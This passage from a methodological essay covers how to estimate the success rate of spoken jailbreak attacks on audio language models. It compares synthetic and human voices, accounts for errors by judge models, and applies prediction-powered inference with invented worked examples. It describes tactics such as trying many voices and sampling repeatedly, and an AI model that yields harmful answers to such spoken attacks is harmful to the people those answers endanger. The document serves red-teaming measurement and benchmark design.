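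An attacker can also make repeated attempts by varying the voice, which helps only to the extent that different voices succeed with different requests. Suppose a team tests 100 requests in 20 voices and each voice succeeds with three requests, for an average success rate of 3%. An attacker who tries all 20 voices can get harmful answers to 60 requests if each voice succeeds with a different three, but to only three requests if the same ones succeed in every voice. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the team publishes only the average.

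The average across voices is the better guide to what happens when a randomly chosen person speaks to a product, provided that the test voices represent its users and are weighted by how common they are. Most people can vary their tone or speed but can't speak in 20 different accents. Someone uploading files can use any voice that software can produce, so the share of requests that succeed in at least one voice is closer to what that attacker could achieve.

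An attacker might instead use one voice for every request. The best choice depends on the model. In *JALMBench*, the British voice raised Spirit LM's attack success rate but halved SALMONN's. The attacker would have to try several voices on the product itself, and chance can make one of them look better than it is. If 20 voices all had a true success rate of 2.5% and the attacker tested each with 100 requests, the highest measured rate would typically be about 6%. Researchers who report the most dangerous voice in a benchmark face the same problem and can correct for it by retesting that voice on new requests.

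## Estimating real success rates from a few human recordings

A few hundred human recordings could show how often spoken attacks succeed with real people, and how wrong a synthetic test of the same requests would be, but only if researchers plan the recordings around a clearly defined rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on what attackers ask for, what they are allowed to try and what counts as harm. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and both tests measure them accurately. Comparing the best of 20 synthetic voices with a single human reading would be a mistake, like comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate.

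### A crossed design

Suppose a team wants to know how often single spoken requests succeed when English speakers use a phone at home. The team draws harmful requests at random from a list, and each volunteer reads some of them into a close microphone in a room with almost no echo. Each volunteer then reads them again in a furnished living room, two metres from the phone. A text-to-speech program clones each volunteer's voice from a separate recording of harmless sentences and reads the same requests.

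The team also measures the living room's impulse response and background noise at the phone, then applies both to the clean human and cloned clips to simulate the room. For the real room, a loudspeaker plays the cloned clips from where the volunteer stood. Each request now exists in six versions, and the table gives invented attack success rates for them, in percent.

| Voice | No reverberation | Simulated room | Real room |
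|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Clones | 5 | 14 | 10 |

The usual benchmark, with synthetic voices in a simulated room, gives a success rate of 14%, while people in the real room succeed 9% of the time. Three differences add up to this 5-point error.

| Source of error | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, without any room | 5 − 6 | −1 |
| Extra effect of reverberation on clones | (14 − 5) − (11 − 6) | +4 |
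| Simulated instead of real room, for people | 11 − 9 | +2 |

Measuring the effects of voices and rooms separately would give the −1 and the +2, for a predicted error of only 1 point. It would miss the 4 points that arise because reverberation affects the cloned voices more than the human ones. Aloufi and colleagues chose synthetic speech partly because collections of natural speech mix the effects of speaker, accent, emotion and recording conditions. Recording the same people and requests in each condition largely avoids that problem.

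The two real-room rates are harder to compare because the clones are played through a loudspeaker, while the people speak live. If the clean human recordings were played through the same loudspeaker, the difference between their rate and the clones' rate would reflect the voice. The difference between their rate and the live speech rate would reflect the loudspeaker and how people adapt their speech to the room.

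### Model settings, repeated answers and the judge

The team should keep the model's version, instructions and sampling settings the same in all conditions, and test the conditions in random order in case the developer updates the model partway through. It should also collect several answers for each clip. If a request succeeds half of the time, two runs of the same clip will disagree half of the time, so collecting only one answer per clip would make human and synthetic speech look less alike than they are.

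The team should average these answers, because counting a request as a success if any answer is harmful gives very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 on 50 written harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded in the main test, which allowed one answer per request. When the model answered each request 100 times, the same judge model rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

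The judge's errors can depend on the kind of answer it scores. Nguyen and colleagues also translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a judge model also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers checked from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English. Counting refusal phrases would also wrongly record a success when an audio language model repeats a request it only partly recognized.

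Because a judge can also mislabel answers to misheard requests, as in Multi-AudioJail, human reviewers should check a random sample of answers from every condition, including answers the judge labelled safe. They should see the request and the answer but not the judge's label or the condition. These checks can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects each attack's success rate for the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. The attack that had looked strongest, which relies on many attempts, then had the lowest rate. Collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

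### Speakers and requests are both samples

More requests from the same six speakers give a more precise average for those six people, but help little in estimating the average for anyone else. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) therefore treats speakers as random draws from a larger population when it compares speech recognition errors between groups. Requests are also a sample if the team wants to draw conclusions about requests not on its list. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about stimuli in brain-scan experiments. Many researchers accept very small sets of stimuli, though few would trust a comparison between two groups of five people.

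*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second estimate has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on all questions of that kind.

If the team spreads the recordings evenly, the variance of an average success rate is roughly

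σ_s²/S + σ_q²/Q + σ_e²/M,

where S is the number of speakers, Q the number of requests and M the number of recordings. The standard deviations σ_s, σ_q and σ_e describe how much results vary between speakers, between requests and for all other reasons. Suppose that they are 6, 25 and 20 percentage points. If six people each read 246 requests, the standard error is about 3.0 points. If 24 people each read about 62 of those requests, the number of recordings is almost the same but the standard error falls to 2.1.

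Psychologists face the same choice between more participants and more trials per participant. *How Many Participants?* simulates experiments using reaction times from more than 400 listeners. With the total number of trials fixed, the ability to detect an effect rose sharply between about 10 and 30 participants. The best number of speakers for a jailbreak test also depends on effort, because recruiting a new speaker takes more work than asking an existing one for another sentence.

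Pairing human and synthetic versions of the same request in the same voice removes any effect that the speaker or request has equally on both, so the comparison needs fewer recordings. The differences still vary because a program may clone one person well and another badly. This is another reason to record several speakers for each accent. Software can calculate a margin of error by repeatedly drawing speakers and requests at random, with replacement, and recomputing the difference each time.

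### Prediction-powered inference

Even an efficient crossed design will cover far fewer requests than a synthetic benchmark. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical method for combining many machine-made predictions with a few trusted measurements. Researchers can apply it to jailbreak tests by treating outcomes from synthetic recordings as the predictions and outcomes from human recordings as the measurements.

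The method starts with the success rate of many requests in synthetic speech. It then adds the average difference between the human and synthetic outcomes for a smaller set of requests presented in both forms:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first sum covers N requests that only the synthetic voice reads, and the second covers n pairs. Each f is 1 if the synthetic version succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each y is the same for the human version. The 95% margin of error is

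1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_f²/N),

where s_d² is the variance of the paired differences and s_f² the variance of the synthetic outcomes.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on galaxy images, among other data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 449 images labelled by people, but only 189 when they added a computer's predictions for the rest. Treating the predictions as human labels gave a narrow confidence interval that did not contain the true share.

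Robotics is a closer comparison to synthetic audio because its researchers combine simulated tests with real ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran a random selection of trials both on a real robot and in simulation. Adding many more simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%, though in one case the simulation was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for robots that handle objects.

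The method assumes the team draws the paired requests at random from the same list as the others. Volunteers who skip the worst requests can break this assumption. Suppose the synthetic rate is 20 points too high for half of the requests and 2 points too high for the other half, so the average error is 11 points. If volunteers record only requests from the second half, a synthetic rate of 30% becomes an estimate of 28% instead of 19%. When a volunteer skips a request, the team should ask someone else to record it. The team should also count the requests that nobody would read.

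The team must also choose the synthetic voice without looking at the paired results. Tuncer and colleagues recommend using a small set of real recordings both to choose the text-to-speech program and to report how well the synthetic set matches real speech. To prevent a chance match from inflating the reported result, the team can choose the program using half of the recordings and report results from the other half.

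The same correction can account for both the judge model's errors and the effect of the voice if people label the answers to the human recordings and the judge labels the answers to all the synthetic ones. The paired difference then includes both.

### A worked example

Suppose that a synthetic voice reads 2,100 requests, and people also record 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the 2,000 requests that nobody recorded, 30% succeed in synthetic speech. Of the 100 pairs, 29 succeed in synthetic speech and 18 when people say them. The estimated success rate for human speech is

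30% + (18% − 29%) = 19%.

The margin of error depends on how often the synthetic and human recordings of the same request give different results. The table shows two patterns, each with 29 synthetic and 18 human successes.

| Outcome of the pair | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions succeed | 18 | 14 |
| Only the synthetic version succeeds | 11 | 15 |
| Only the human version succeeds | 0 | 4 |
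| Neither succeeds | 71 | 67 |

The 100 human recordings alone give a rate of 18%, with a margin of about 7.5 points. In pattern A, the differences have a variance of 0.11 − 0.11², or about 0.098, and the combined estimate has a margin of about 6.5 points. A team would need about 136 human recordings to get the same precision without synthetic speech.

In pattern B, the variance of the differences is 0.19 − 0.11², or about 0.178, and the margin grows to about 8.5 points. Adding the synthetic results makes the estimate worse, leaving it only as precise as one from 78 human recordings alone. With these success rates, the combined estimate is more precise than one from the human recordings alone only if fewer than about 15 of the 100 pairs disagree.

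These margins assume that the pairs are independent. If ten people each record ten requests, the differences from the same person may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 pairs carry as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the margin in pattern A rises from 6.5 to 8.7 points. Having fifty people record two requests each would avoid most of this loss.

### Giving the synthetic results less weight

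The basic method treats each synthetic success as if it raised the chance of a human success from 0 to 1. In pattern A, 62% of the requests that succeed in synthetic speech also succeed when people speak them, and none of the requests that fail in synthetic speech do. In pattern B, the shares are 48% and 6%. A synthetic success therefore raises the chance of a human success by about 0.62 in pattern A and 0.43 in pattern B.

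Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, adjust for this by giving the synthetic results a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the pairs + λ × (synthetic rate on the other requests − synthetic rate on the pairs).

A weight of 0 ignores the synthetic results, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

where the covariance Cov(y, f) measures how far human and synthetic successes occur on the same requests. The best weights are about 0.58 in pattern A and 0.40 in pattern B. The table shows the margins of error, with the equivalent number of human recordings in brackets.

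| Method | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings alone | 7.5 points (100) | 7.5 points (100) |
| Basic method | 6.5 points (136) | 8.5 points (78) |
| Weighted method | 5.3 points (about 200) | 6.6 points (about 130) |

The weighted estimates of the success rate are 18.6% and 18.4%. On its own, a synthetic set with an 11-point error would be worth only about eight human recordings by Tuncer and colleagues' measure. In pattern A it adds as much as 100 human recordings, because the paired recordings correct its average error and the synthetic results still help predict which requests succeed.

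The weight is itself an estimate, and with few recordings it can be so poor that weighting does more harm than good. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for outcomes that follow a bell curve, weighting helps only if the correlation between human and synthetic results is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 recordings and 0.24 for 20. The threshold is different for outcomes that are either success or failure, but the correlations in patterns A and B, 0.73 and 0.50, are high enough that weighting very probably helps.

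Mani and colleagues also found that the margin tends to be too narrow if the same recordings determine both the weight and the estimate. A team can avoid this by splitting the recordings in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. With a bell curve and 100 recordings, splitting raises the required correlation to about 0.14.

Success rates are harder to estimate when successes are rare. If a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests, 100 recordings will contain about three successes, too few to estimate a weight. If all 100 pairs agree, the formula gives the correction no uncertainty, although up to about 3% of all pairs could still disagree. Badithela and colleagues use an interval method that remains valid for small samples, which would be safer here.

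The team could also use the synthetic results to decide what to record. Suppose that 60 of 2,000 requests succeed in synthetic speech. People could record all 60, plus 200 chosen at random from the other 1,940. Each of those 200 represents 9.7 requests. If 40 of the 60 and one of the 200 succeed when spoken by people, the estimated success rate is (40 + 9.7)/2,000, or about 2.5%. That one success among the 200 accounts for about a fifth of the estimate, so the team would want more recordings of requests that failed in synthetic speech.

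A small pilot can show how many recordings the full study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of trusted measurements needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the truth. In the worked example, a margin of 3 points would require about 630 human recordings without synthetic results. Under the rule, pattern A would require about 290, but this assumes an almost unlimited number of synthetic results. With 2,000 synthetic results, the team would need about 350 human recordings for pattern A and 505 for pattern B.

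### Adjusting for the accents, rooms and devices in use

A random sample of requests does not guarantee a realistic mix of speakers and places. Volunteers may record mostly on phones in quiet rooms, while many customers talk to a smart speaker in a kitchen. If the team knows how common each condition is in use, it can estimate the success rate separately for each one and calculate

rate in use = Σ wₖ Rₖ,

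where wₖ is the share of use in condition k and Rₖ is the estimated success rate there. The table shows an invented example with 200 human recordings.

| Condition | Recordings | Share of use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone in a quiet room | 160 | 40% | 10% |
| Smart speaker in a kitchen | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| Car | 10 | 20% | 30% |

The average success rate across the recordings is 12.5%, but the estimated rate in real use is 18%. The margin of error rises from about 4.5 points to 8.3 because the ten car recordings account for nearly half of the variance in the second estimate. Recording more people in cars would improve the estimate much more than recording more people in quiet rooms.

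Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference still works with this kind of reweighting if two requirements are met. Within each recording condition, outcomes must be as likely in use as in the test, and the trusted data must cover every condition found in use. The first requirement could fail if people ask for different things in cars than at home, or if attackers choose different devices from other users. The shares should therefore describe the kind of attack the team wants to measure.

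If nobody recorded speech in a car, reweighting can't estimate the success rate there. Leaving out cars and rescaling the other shares gives 15%, which assumes that cars have the same average rate as the phone and the smart speaker. Without that assumption, the overall rate in use could be anywhere from 12%, if attacks in cars never succeed, to 32%, if they always do. Synthetic clips with car noise could narrow this range only if the difference between synthetic and human speech is about the same in cars as elsewhere, which the team couldn't check without recordings from cars.

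Testing combinations of conditions quickly uses up the recordings. Five accents, four rooms and three devices make 60 combinations, so 300 recordings would leave five for each. A statistical model can give more precise estimates from the same recordings by assuming that each accent, room and device shifts the success rate by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions. But the crossed design may show that reverberation affects some voices more than others, and the model would then have to include that interaction.

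### What a benchmark should report

Tuncer and colleagues end their study with a reporting checklist for synthetic speech recognition tests. It asks for the text-to-speech program and voices, a small set of real recordings, the agreement on rankings and individual sentences, the difference in error rate for each recogniser, and the worth of the synthetic set. A jailbreak benchmark also has to describe the model, the judge and the attack. An adapted checklist could include:

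- **The rate being estimated:** the kinds of requests, speakers, rooms and devices it covers, and how many attempts an attacker gets.
- **Synthetic speech:** the text-to-speech program, its version and voices, whether it cloned the human speakers, and the exact settings of every edit. For simulated rooms, this includes the source of the impulse response, the reverberation time, the distance to the microphone and any added noise.
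- **Human recordings:** the number of speakers for each accent, the rooms and devices, how the team chose and assigned the requests, and how many requests volunteers skipped.
- **The model:** its version, settings and instructions, any other safeguards, the test dates, and how many answers each clip received.
- **The judge:** its definition of harm, and its error rates against blind human labels in each condition.
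- **Understanding:** the share of requests that the model understood in each condition, along with the word error rate.
- **Rankings:** how well the order of the models agrees between human and synthetic speech, with a margin of error.
- **Paired outcomes:** for each model, the number of requests that succeed in both forms, only in synthetic speech, only in human speech, and in neither.
- **The combined estimate:** the success rate with and without the synthetic results, the weight given to them, and margins that treat both speakers and requests as samples.
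- **Coverage:** the shares used for reweighting, and any condition found in use that nobody recorded.

Before seeing any results, the team should also decide how close the synthetic and human rates must be for the benchmark to pass, as Tuncer and colleagues did.

The four paired counts take up one line per model and let readers calculate both success rates, the share of false alarms, the best weight and an approximate margin of error. JALMBench already has the recordings to produce these counts for its 12 models, and it could publish the counts without releasing anyone's voice.
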